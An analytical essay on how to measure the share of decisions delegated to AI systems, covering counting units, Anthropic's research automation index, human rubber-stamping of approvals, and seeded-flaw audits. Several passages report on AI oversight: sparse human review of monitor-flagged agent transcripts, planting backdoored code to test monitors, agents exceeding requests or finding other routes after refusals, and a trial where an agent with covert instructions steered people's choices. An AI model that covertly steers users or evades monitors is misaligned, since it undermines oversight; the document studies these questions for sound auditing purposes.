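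The Dane County trial randomised by case. An earlier analysis found no sign that seeing recommendations in some cases affected the judge's decisions in others, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. They propose randomising the decision-makers instead, so that some always have the tool, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at different times.

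A deeper problem with the counterfactual measure is that it leaves out decisions the AI made whenever a human would have chosen the same thing. Suppose an agent pays 900 refunds without asking anyone, and a clerk would have made the same choice on 882 of them. Only the other 18, or 2%, count as delegated, although no human considered any of the 900. The better the agent imitates the clerk, the closer the delegated share gets to zero. A counterfactual weight is useful for estimating how AI changes results, but it can't replace a count of the decisions the AI made.

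### A weight chosen in advance

Some organisations could choose a weight instead of estimating one. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes combining an AI system's recommendation with a reference recommendation from a process that the organisation has validated independently:

executed recommendation = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation follows the reference, to 1, where it fully delegates to the AI system. If the AI system recommends putting 60% of a portfolio into shares and the reference recommends 40%, an α of 0.25 means the organisation puts 45% into shares. A policy adjusts α as evidence about the system's reliability changes, balancing the expected gain against several drawbacks, including the risk of acting on uncertain beliefs and the burden of human intervention.

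Because the organisation sets α, an auditor can read it from the records, but α describes only the last step. If analysts used AI to prepare the reference recommendation, the system's influence is greater than α. The reference also needn't be a human judgement, so 1 − α isn't necessarily a human share. And many decisions, such as which applicant to hire, can't be averaged.

The formula can also give the weight, α, from observed choices. In the hiring experiment, people without advice favoured neither group, so the reference is 50%. If advice that always favoured one group (100%) moved them to 90%, they moved 40 of the 50 points between the reference and the advice, so α was 0.8. This is a rough average for one experimental task and should not be applied to employers in general.

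### The cost of estimating weights

Estimating weights takes a lot of data. The Dane County trial used nearly 1,900 cases to study one type of decision, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. A company would need a separate trial for each type of decision, and might have to repeat it whenever the AI system or the staff's habits changed. A trial can also do harm by withholding useful advice. If the child protection results are right, some children in the control group were hospitalized for injuries that access to the score would have prevented.

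Without a trial, an auditor has to assume the weights, and two auditors could easily choose 0.3 and 0.7 for the same shortlist. The court that treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision avoided this problem by asking only whether the lender drew strongly on it. This yes-or-no test is easier to apply, but it doesn't measure the degree of influence, as weights are meant to.

Human advisers and human-made tools influence decisions too. An assistant who cuts 1,000 applicants to ten supplies 6.64 bits, the same as an AI system that makes the same cut, and a paper form that asks about degrees but not experience can also determine who gets hired. If an employer replaces the assistant with an AI system that draws up the same shortlists, AI's weight rises from zero to two-thirds, but the recruiter has as much say as before. An auditor who wants to know whether people have lost influence should therefore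 estimate the assistant's weight too.

Even then, the weights may not add up to 1. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because an AI system's score falls below a cutoff that a manager set. If either a slightly higher score or a slightly lower cutoff would have reversed the result, the system and the manager each have a counterfactual weight of 1 for the same refusal.

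## Counting single actions or rating whole tasks

Auditors who agree on who made every choice can still report different delegated shares if they disagree about where one decision ends and the next begins. Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to arrange a trip to a conference, and the agent makes 40 tool calls. Most run searches, open web pages or fill in forms, but three make purchases: a flight for $600, a hotel room for $350 and a train ticket for $50. The employee approves only the flight. Only the hotel booking is refundable.

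Under the rule that counts only unapproved actions, an auditor could report any of these shares for the trip:

| What the auditor counts | Total | Unapproved | Delegated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 40 | 39 | 98% |
| Purchases | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Money spent | $1,000 | $400 | 40% |
| Non-refundable money | $650 | $50 | 8% |

The employee might object that the whole trip was one decision. The share is then either 0% or 100%, depending on whether approving the flight counts as approving the trip.

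An auditor could shorten the list by counting only selections that take effect. This would include purchases but leave out searches, which change nothing outside the agent's work. But the searches determined which hotels the agent compared, and each purchase contains smaller choices, such as departure time and room type.

A developer can change the count of actions without changing the trip. If an update lets the agent buy the flight, the room and the train ticket in one call, the 40 calls become 38 and the three purchases become one. Similarly, an agent can delete a thousand files with a thousand calls or with one call that runs a script.

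### Two hundred food decisions a day

Counts of human decisions have the same weakness. In *Mindless Eating* (2007), Wansink and Sobal asked people how many decisions about food and drink they made in a day, and the average answer was about 14. They also asked about the parts of each choice, such as what, when, where and how much to eat, and combining these answers across meals, snacks and drinks gave an average of about 227. This became the famous claim that people make over 200 food decisions a day, nearly all without noticing.

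In 2025, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development argued that the larger number resulted from the way the questions were asked. People tend to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of something separately than when they estimate the whole, which psychologists call the subadditivity effect. On this account, the gap between 14 and 227 does not show that people make about 213 decisions unconsciously. A questionnaire that also asked about sauces and second helpings might well have produced an even higher number.

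An agent's software records each tool call as it happens, so the log doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. But the software's designers still choose how finely to divide the work, much as Wansink and Sobal did with meals. A count of tool calls is therefore most useful for comparing the same software in two different months, and much less useful for comparing two products, or an agent with a person.

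### Which actions get into the sample

The choice of unit also affects what a random sample represents. Suppose a firm runs 100 agent sessions, of which ten are coding sessions with 200 tool calls each and 90 are customer service sessions with four calls each. Staff approve every action in the customer service sessions and none in the coding sessions. The delegated share is 10% by session but 85% by call, because the coding sessions produced 2,000 of the 2,360 calls. A larger random sample of calls would estimate the 85% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 10%.

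Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its sample of API tool calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but not necessarily half of the agents or the jobs people gave them.

The usual correction is to weight each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session. In the example, a coding call would count as 1/200 and a customer-service call as 1/4, which brings the share back to 10%. An auditor has to know which calls belong to the same session. Anthropic can't reliably tell for its API customers, but the firms that build the agents usually could.

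The 85% figure is the right one for estimating how many unreviewed changes agents make to computer systems, since something can go wrong with each call. The 10% is better for measuring how often staff hand over a job.

### Money, reversibility and stakes

If every item has equal weight, opening a file counts as much as wiring a deposit. The most obvious alternative is to weight items by the money involved, which works well for refunds, loans and purchases. It works badly for decisions that have no price, such as an agent's edit to a medical record or rejection of a job applicant. One large payment can also dominate the total. The employee approved one of the three purchases for the trip, but it made up 60% of the money.

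An auditor could instead count only actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its 998,481 tool calls were irreversible, so about 8,000 would count. That is few enough to study closely, but the count would leave out reversible mistakes that nobody notices. Whether an action counts would also depend on timing, since a hotel room that is refundable on Monday may not be on Friday.

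Stakes are closest to what most people care about and the hardest to measure. The train ticket cost only $50, but if the train arrives after the employee's talk, the other $950 is wasted. Neither price nor reversibility captures this, because the ticket's importance depends on the purpose of the trip.

Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. An auditor can use these scores to sort actions into high-risk and low-risk groups and report each group's share, but shouldn't add them up. A group of calls about moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, while a group that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7. If the scores were used as weights, moving the sodium would count for less than three reminders. The researchers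 treat the scores as comparative indicators, not precise measurements.

### Automation and augmentation

Another approach is to rate how a person and an AI system divided a whole task instead of counting actions. The simplest such rating has two values. Anthropic uses one in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, and describes the distinction as whether people prefer to delegate to Claude (automation) or collaborate with it (augmentation).

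Anthropic's first report classed 57% of use as augmentation and 43% as automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic put automation at about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service, and at 77% among businesses using the API. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) analysed transcripts from November 2025 and found that augmentation made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations, while automation still dominated API traffic.

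The difference between the two services makes a single overall percentage hard to interpret. The September figures average about 64% automation if both services count equally, but 74% if the API counts nine times as much as the chat service. A company's overall percentage could therefore rise because more of its customers started using the API, even if nobody changed how they worked on either service.

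The split is also based on who did the work, which may not be who made the decision. Suppose a tenant asks Claude to write a letter to a landlord, reads it and decides not to send it. This looks like automation because Claude wrote the letter, but the tenant made the only decision that took effect. Another tenant spends an hour discussing three flats with Claude and then rents the one it favours. That looks like augmentation, although Claude may have strongly influenced the choice. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Axios that the distinctions between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" are subtle.

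### Epoch AI's six levels

A finer scale can separate some of the cases that the two-way split combines. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes one for the work of building AI systems. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks. Economists often use it to study automation, but its tasks are broad. One task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could cover nearly everything an AI researcher does.

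Epoch AI therefore compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle at an AI company. Under "monitoring runs", for example, people watch a model's training, catch problems and correct them. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI systems automated it.

| Level | Name | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
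| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a human still makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves the outputs |
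| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI describes the ratings as "quite subjective" and invites others to develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks. Two raters could easily disagree about whether a researcher who checks on an agent every hour is directing it closely (level 3) or supervising it (level 4).

The size of each task is also a choice. Epoch AI's researchers split a task whenever AI could plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided work that requires "taste", such as judging whether to scale up a training recipe, more finely because people disagree about how well AI can do such work. These are sensible ways to make a list informative, but they affect any share computed from it. Suppose AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, or 25%. If someone splits one of those 15 into six smaller tasks, all led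 by AI, the share rises to 20 of 65, or 31%.

A list of human tasks may also go out of date as AI takes on more of the work. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need to write a memo of key findings if they have other ways to communicate with one another. The share of tasks counted as automated would then depend on whether the memo stays in the denominator, is rated as automated, or is dropped from the list, even though the same work gets done.

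### Anthropic's research automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright, applied this scale to the company's own research and development. Anthropic wanted to show the public how much of the work of building AI systems is now done by AI.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. Anthropic sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation levels.

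In August 2026, 26% of the work was at "leads" on the index, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above and none of the measured work was fully autonomous, so more than 64% was at exactly "collaborates". *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on KSL, gives the starting point as 1% in March instead.

This is a large change in half a year, but the share at "leads" depends heavily on where the boundary with "collaborates" falls. If most of the work was already at level 3 in February, moving a quarter of it up one level would produce the whole increase and raise the average rating by only a quarter of a level. If much of it was at level 2, the underlying change was bigger. Publishing the percentage at every level for both months would show which happened.

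Using Claude as the grader could bias the ratings, since Anthropic sells Claude and is also campaigning on the pace of AI development. It is hard to predict whether any error would make the ratings too high or too low. In the earlier study of tool calls, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. If it makes the same mistake with research tasks, it will rate some of them too low, and 26% is an underestimate. The sample may also miss work that people discussed in person or that agents did without leaving much trace in the documents. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor measurements like these.

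### Approval at the "leads" level

The figure "Claude leads 26% of the work" refers to level 4, where a human still approves the outputs. If only unapproved actions count as delegated and the unit is the finished task, the delegated share in the index would be zero. A share of 26% is defensible if a human decides only by directing the work closely. The "over 90%" figure includes level 3, where humans still make the decisions, so it measures how widely people use AI in research rather than how much they delegate to it.

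The approval at level 4 may be superficial. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Many have started building tools that make the agents' work easier to monitor. An employee who approves a task may therefore have read only a summary or a sample of the work.

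A human can also approve a result without approving the choices that led to it. If an agent tries 30 ways to speed up a program and its supervisor accepts the fastest, the supervisor has decided to adopt that version, but the agent decided which 30 to try and when to stop. The task as a whole then counts as one approved decision, though it may include hundreds of decisions about single actions that the supervisor never approved.

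### A billion decisions and no autonomous tasks

This gap is wide in Anthropic's own figures. The company reported no fully autonomous work, yet in the same publication it analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. According to KSL, software screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month.

People can't have examined more than a small part of the billion decisions. Even at two seconds each, as with the clerk's kettle refund, approving them all would take about 556,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for nearly 3,500 people. Under the rule that counts unapproved actions, almost all of them must therefore have been delegated, unless people approved them in large batches.

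The two results are consistent because one counts actions and the other rates whole tasks. A journalist could truthfully write that AI makes nearly all the decisions in Anthropic's research or that it does none of that research autonomously. Readers would get a better picture if the journalist included both statements and specified whether each refers to single actions or whole tasks.

The figures also give a rough estimate of how many decisions an agent makes in an hour. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at a time in August. If they ran round the clock, they worked about 22 million hours in total and each made about 45 recorded decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. This rate covers one company's software in one month, and it would be a mistake to use it elsewhere. If every click counts as a choice, a person at a desk also makes far more than 45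 an hour.

Hours are another unit. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, the hours worked by interactive AI agents at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours by six to one, which would give AI about 86% of the total. But agents spend time waiting, as people do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle until a human responds. If the six-to-one ratio includes that waiting, the agents' active hours were only about 1.2 times the employees' hours, or 55% of the total.

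Tasks vary in size even more than tool calls do. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. They estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents generated, reading full-time. A list of tasks might count this as one item, next to a task that took a single agent ten minutes. Weighting tasks by human working time doesn't help much either, because no human had solved the problem.

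Some measures of automation don't involve counting actions or rating tasks. An AI company could publish how its researchers divide their time, or what share of its research budget goes to computers and other capital rather than staff. Timesheets and accounts make these numbers easier to check. If the share spent on computers rose, that would suggest that machines are doing more of the research, but it could also mean that researchers are running larger experiments of their own choosing.

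### When an average hides a closed loop

A November 2026 report by Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to the use of averages such as the 26%. Humans may remain somewhat involved in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of it. That line could then improve AI systems more or less automatically, and the average wouldn't reveal it.

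Suppose a laboratory has 20 lines of research with five tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. Those 26 could include one or two tasks in each line, so that humans do much of the work in every line. Or they could include every task in five lines and one task in a sixth. The laboratory would report 26% in both cases. Pistillo and colleagues recommend publishing an automation level for each category of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task.

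The objection is sound, and it also applies outside AI research. A bank that automates a quarter of its tasks might have spread the automation evenly, or it might have left one kind of loan entirely to software. But flagging such lines of work wouldn't show that humans had lost control of them, because a human still approves the outputs of a task at level 4. A line of work made up of level 5 tasks would be stronger evidence of lost control, and Anthropic reported no work at that level.

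### Execution, review, direction-setting and authorisation

Pistillo and colleagues also separate the functions that a company can hand over to AI agents:

- Execution is doing the research work, such as writing code or preparing training data.
- Review is checking the agents' work and watching for harmful behaviour.
- Direction-setting is deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run.
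- Authorisation is approving decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting a costly training run or releasing a model.

These functions roughly match Fama and Jensen's four steps. Execution corresponds to implementation, review to monitoring, direction-setting to initiation, and authorisation to ratification. They differ mainly in scale. The steps can describe a single refund, while the functions describe how an AI company runs its research.

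Pistillo and colleagues conclude that execution is close to fully delegated at the leading companies. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work.

AI now does much of the review as well. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people review at most one in a million. These figures cover only safety monitoring on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They exclude employees' checks of work they asked for, so they don't contradict the finding that humans approve outputs at the "leads" level.

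Humans still control more of the decision-making. They set the broad direction of research and authorise the most consequential steps, although Pistillo and colleagues see early signs that this is changing. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a human was setting the direction. An auditor would credit that project to AI if they counted experiments, but to the human if they counted research directions.

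The report's summary claims more than its evidence supports. It cites the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including safety assessments and whether to deploy a model. But the index rates the work as a whole, so agents could lead 26% of it, or even 80%, without authorising any releases. A later part of the report says that consequential decisions remain under human control.

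Rating each function separately would avoid this kind of inference, but the functions need different measures. For direction-setting, Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, alongside the automation levels. This is similar to weighting decisions by money. An agent that can choose any experiment but has almost no computing power has less control over the research than one that picks from a short list but has much more computing power.

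A percentage is least useful for authorisation. If a company decides four times a year whether to release a major model, an agent could make all four decisions and barely change a percentage based on 15,000 tasks. Epoch AI's list includes some important choices, such as what goes into the company's main model, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to name the decisions they reserve for humans, disclose any that an agent made anyway, and test whether the humans really exercise judgement. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not yet said which ones.

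## Telling careful approval from rubber-stamping

To count rubber-stamped approvals as delegated decisions, an auditor needs the examination rate *q*, which an approval log doesn't record. The log shows the approval rate, but a high rate can result from either rubber-stamping or careful review of an accurate system.

Suppose that a share *e* of the system's proposals are bad, and that a reviewer who examines a bad one catches it with probability *s*. If the reviewer never rejects a good proposal, then

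approval rate = 1 − *e* × *q* × *s*

An approval rate of 98% can result from a system that errs 5% of the time and a reviewer who catches 40% of its errors (*qs* = 0.4), in which case 30 bad proposals in every thousand get through. It can also result from a system that errs 2% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error.

The same problem affects the best-known figure for coding agents. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Every row of this table is consistent with that rate:

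| Bad proposals (*e*) | Share of them caught (*qs*) | Bad proposals approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 70% | 30 |
| 20% | 35% | 130 |
| 50% | 14% | 430 |

Anthropic mentions the 93% approval rate while discussing "approval fatigue", when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue is plausible in anyone who answers prompts all day, but the 93% is weak evidence of it. If users rejected only bad proposals, at least 7% of the proposals would have been bad, but users presumably reject some good ones too, for instance because they have changed their minds or would rather run the command themselves.

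Users may also disagree about which actions are bad. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked, which one user might reject and another might welcome. Agents look for another way to do a task after a refusal, so a single refusal can lead to further approval prompts and change the approval rate, even if the user is just as careful as before. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

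Some users read every prompt and still can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Here *q* could be 1 and *s* close to zero.

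### Override records in Spain and Poland

Older public-sector systems have similar records. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU institutions' data protection regulator (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have corrected every error if VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of the errors if it was wrong in 20%. The regulator accepts that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it raises doubts about whether officers used their own judgement.

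From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers could formally override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those offices might have read the whole file, seen that the category was wrong and still left it unchanged.

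The formula therefore needs another factor, *p*, for the chance that a reviewer who spots a bad proposal actually refuses it:

approval rate = 1 − *e* × *q* × *s* × *p*

If an office forbids overrides, a low override rate shows almost nothing about how much attention its advisers paid. It does show that they had little real authority, so an auditor who cares about who controlled the outcome could still count the cases as delegated.

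Overrides, even frequent ones, are evidence of useful review only if reviewers reject bad proposals more often than good ones. EDPS describes a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, on hiring and lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from a system that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

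### Seconds per decision at Cigna

Review times look like more direct evidence, since nobody can examine a file in less time than it takes to read it. The best-known case involves the US health insurer Cigna's PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). PXDX is much simpler than a modern AI agent. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis.

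In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing off on denials of mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..." Company documents showed over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, and that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about five words in 1.2 seconds. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case. The company says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

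The number of denials provides a check that doesn't depend on the disputed average. According to a company scorecard seen by ProPublica, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for nearly 80 doctors.

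Whether ten seconds is too short depends on what the doctor was supposed to do. It may be plenty of time to confirm that a diagnosis code isn't on a list, but then the doctor is only repeating the software's check. The list already determines the result, so an auditor who attributes decisions to whoever sets limits that leave no choice would attribute these denials to the people who wrote it. If the doctor was supposed to judge whether a patient needed a test, ten seconds is too short, because that requires reading at least some of the patient's records.

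Cigna's customers sued, alleging that their insurance policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that it was its doctors who used the algorithm. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court in California rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because this conflicted with the plan's plain language.

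In that ruling, the court let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead but dismissed the customers' claims for unpaid benefits. It also ruled on allegations, before either side had proved anything. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and trial was set for 30 November 2027. The litigation had therefore not yet established how long the doctors spent on each claim.

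It is also unclear how many of the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80% of the denials that customers appealed were overturned, but ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. If 5% did appeal, the share of all denials that were wrong would be 4% if every unappealed denial was correct, and 80% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. Even an overturned denial may have been reasonable given the original file, since Cigna says its doctors reverse denials when they receive new evidence of medical necessity.

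Speed is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping when the reviewer has help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant improved reviewers' average accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time per requirement by over 25%. An auditor who set a minimum review time based on unaided reviewers might have rejected some of the better reviews as too quick.

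Long review times prove even less, because the refund clerk may leave a proposal on the screen while at lunch. Quick approvals can also mislead, because the clerk may read 20 proposals carefully and then approve them all in 20 seconds. Timing can prove only that nobody examined a proposal, and only if the total time is too short to read what matters.

### Planting known bad proposals

A seeded-flaw test avoids much of this guesswork by putting known bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. At airports, the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often screeners spot the weapons. US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions.

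Pistillo and colleagues cite both precedents in proposing similar tests for AI companies. A tester might plant a code change with a hidden backdoor and see whether it gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. The tester would also send flawed proposals from AI agents to the people who authorise major decisions, and count how many they override. Apollo Research has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

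The catch rate estimates *qs* directly, because the tester knows every planted proposal is bad. Suppose the clerk approves 98% of real refunds and catches 20 of 50 planted ones. Then *qs* is about 0.4, and the formula gives an *e* of about 5%. With 50 planted refunds, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from roughly 26% to 54%, but it rules out perfect review.

The delegated share depends on *q* alone. Since *s* can't exceed 1, *q* must be at least as high as the catch rate, so a 40% catch rate means the clerk rubber-stamped at most 60% of the planted proposals. To estimate *q* more closely, the tester can plant flaws that nobody who opened the file could miss, such as a refund for a customer whose message says the kettle works perfectly. The flaw shouldn't be visible in the summary on the clerk's screen. A $4,000 kettle there would make almost any clerk open the file,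 so the tester would learn little about the clerk's usual habits.

A clerk who rejected everything would catch every planted flaw, so the tester should compare the rejection rates for planted and ordinary proposals. In this example the clerk rejects 40% of the planted refunds and 2% of the ordinary ones, which is good evidence that the clerk does some checking.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A clerk who hears that this week's refunds include fakes will read them more carefully. Planting many flaws also inflates the catch rate, since people are less vigilant when errors are rare. A tester can reduce both problems by planting a few flaws at unpredictable times throughout the year. Reviewers may then stay more careful all year, which the EDPS considers a benefit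 of the airport system. But their catch rate wouldn't apply to an office that doesn't run such tests.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) shows how a laboratory version can work. Each participant's session with an AI assistant included 11 actions the task required and 7 that went too far. At the end, participants saw a list of the actions that had taken place and marked each as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. This last step is worth copying because it shows whether the reviewer agrees with the tester about what counts as a flaw. But 39% of the actions went too far, a much higher share than most real reviewers would see.

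The method suits frequent, routine approvals best. The shop can plant 50 fake refund requests among thousands of real ones and have its software cancel any that the clerk approves. An AI company that releases four major models a year can't hide a fake release proposal among the real ones. Even if it could, it would learn very little from seeing three fakes out of four caught. It could test the people who authorise releases in an exercise, but they would know it was an exercise.

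### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers have long used laboratory tests of this kind to study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

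A more recent trial found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without an AI system. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted observations, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of those, or 78%. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the agreement may not have been rubber-stamping. In the other 12, a correct diagnosis became incorrect, while the AI's help corrected 477 diagnoses.

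The two experiments differ in where the errors came from. Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions to make wrong, so many of those mammograms may have been easy to read without help. The lung system made its own mistakes, probably on difficult cases that people also get wrong. A careful reviewer can still miss the error in such a case, so low catch rates for a system's natural mistakes may reflect a low *s*. Planted flaws can be easier or harder to spot than the ones that matter in practice.

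The rate of harmful changes also depends heavily on the denominator. The 12 harmful changes are 10% of the cases where the lung system was wrong, but only 0.2% of all assisted observations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses all assessments as the denominator for another pathology experiment, in which experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a sample. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and correct advice fixed a mistake in another 29. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

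People outside medicine have also resisted bad advice fairly well. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed an AI system's incorrect advice in 9.0% of 1,592 trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. If the advice was correct in some of those trials, people followed a larger share of the incorrect advice than these percentages. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice problems that the system doesn't mention, which is a serious gap when applying the results to people who review an agent's proposals.

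Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in which people made research decisions with an AI agent that had covert instructions to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen the same option without it.

People defer too, not only machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, who gave people advice written entirely by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people's answers significantly worse whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

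The results vary too widely for an auditor to take *q* from the literature and apply it to a particular office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A radiologist's 19.8% is almost no help in estimating the figure for a refund clerk. The experiments still show that professional training and a formal right to refuse don't guarantee independent judgement, and that some groups of reviewers do far better than others.

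### What to record

An auditor who wants to publish a delegated share that includes rubber-stamped approvals should record at least four things besides the approval rate.

Someone other than the original reviewer has to estimate the error rate, *e*. A second person can check a random sample of proposals without knowing which ones the first person approved. The sample must include approved proposals, because complaints and appeals cover only the people who objected. Where there is time, the second person should reach a decision before seeing the AI system's proposal, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did.

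The catch rate should be reported with the number of planted flaws, a description of them and the rejection rate for ordinary proposals. A clerk who catches 90% of planted refunds to customers who never complained may not catch 90% of forged receipts.

Review times are most useful as a distribution. An average of 30 seconds could mean that a clerk spends 30 seconds on every refund, or five minutes on one in ten and almost nothing on the rest. An auditor should estimate how long it takes to read the minimum information needed for a decision, and report the share of approvals that took less time than that. Timing should start when the reviewer opens the file, and the auditor should report batch approvals separately.

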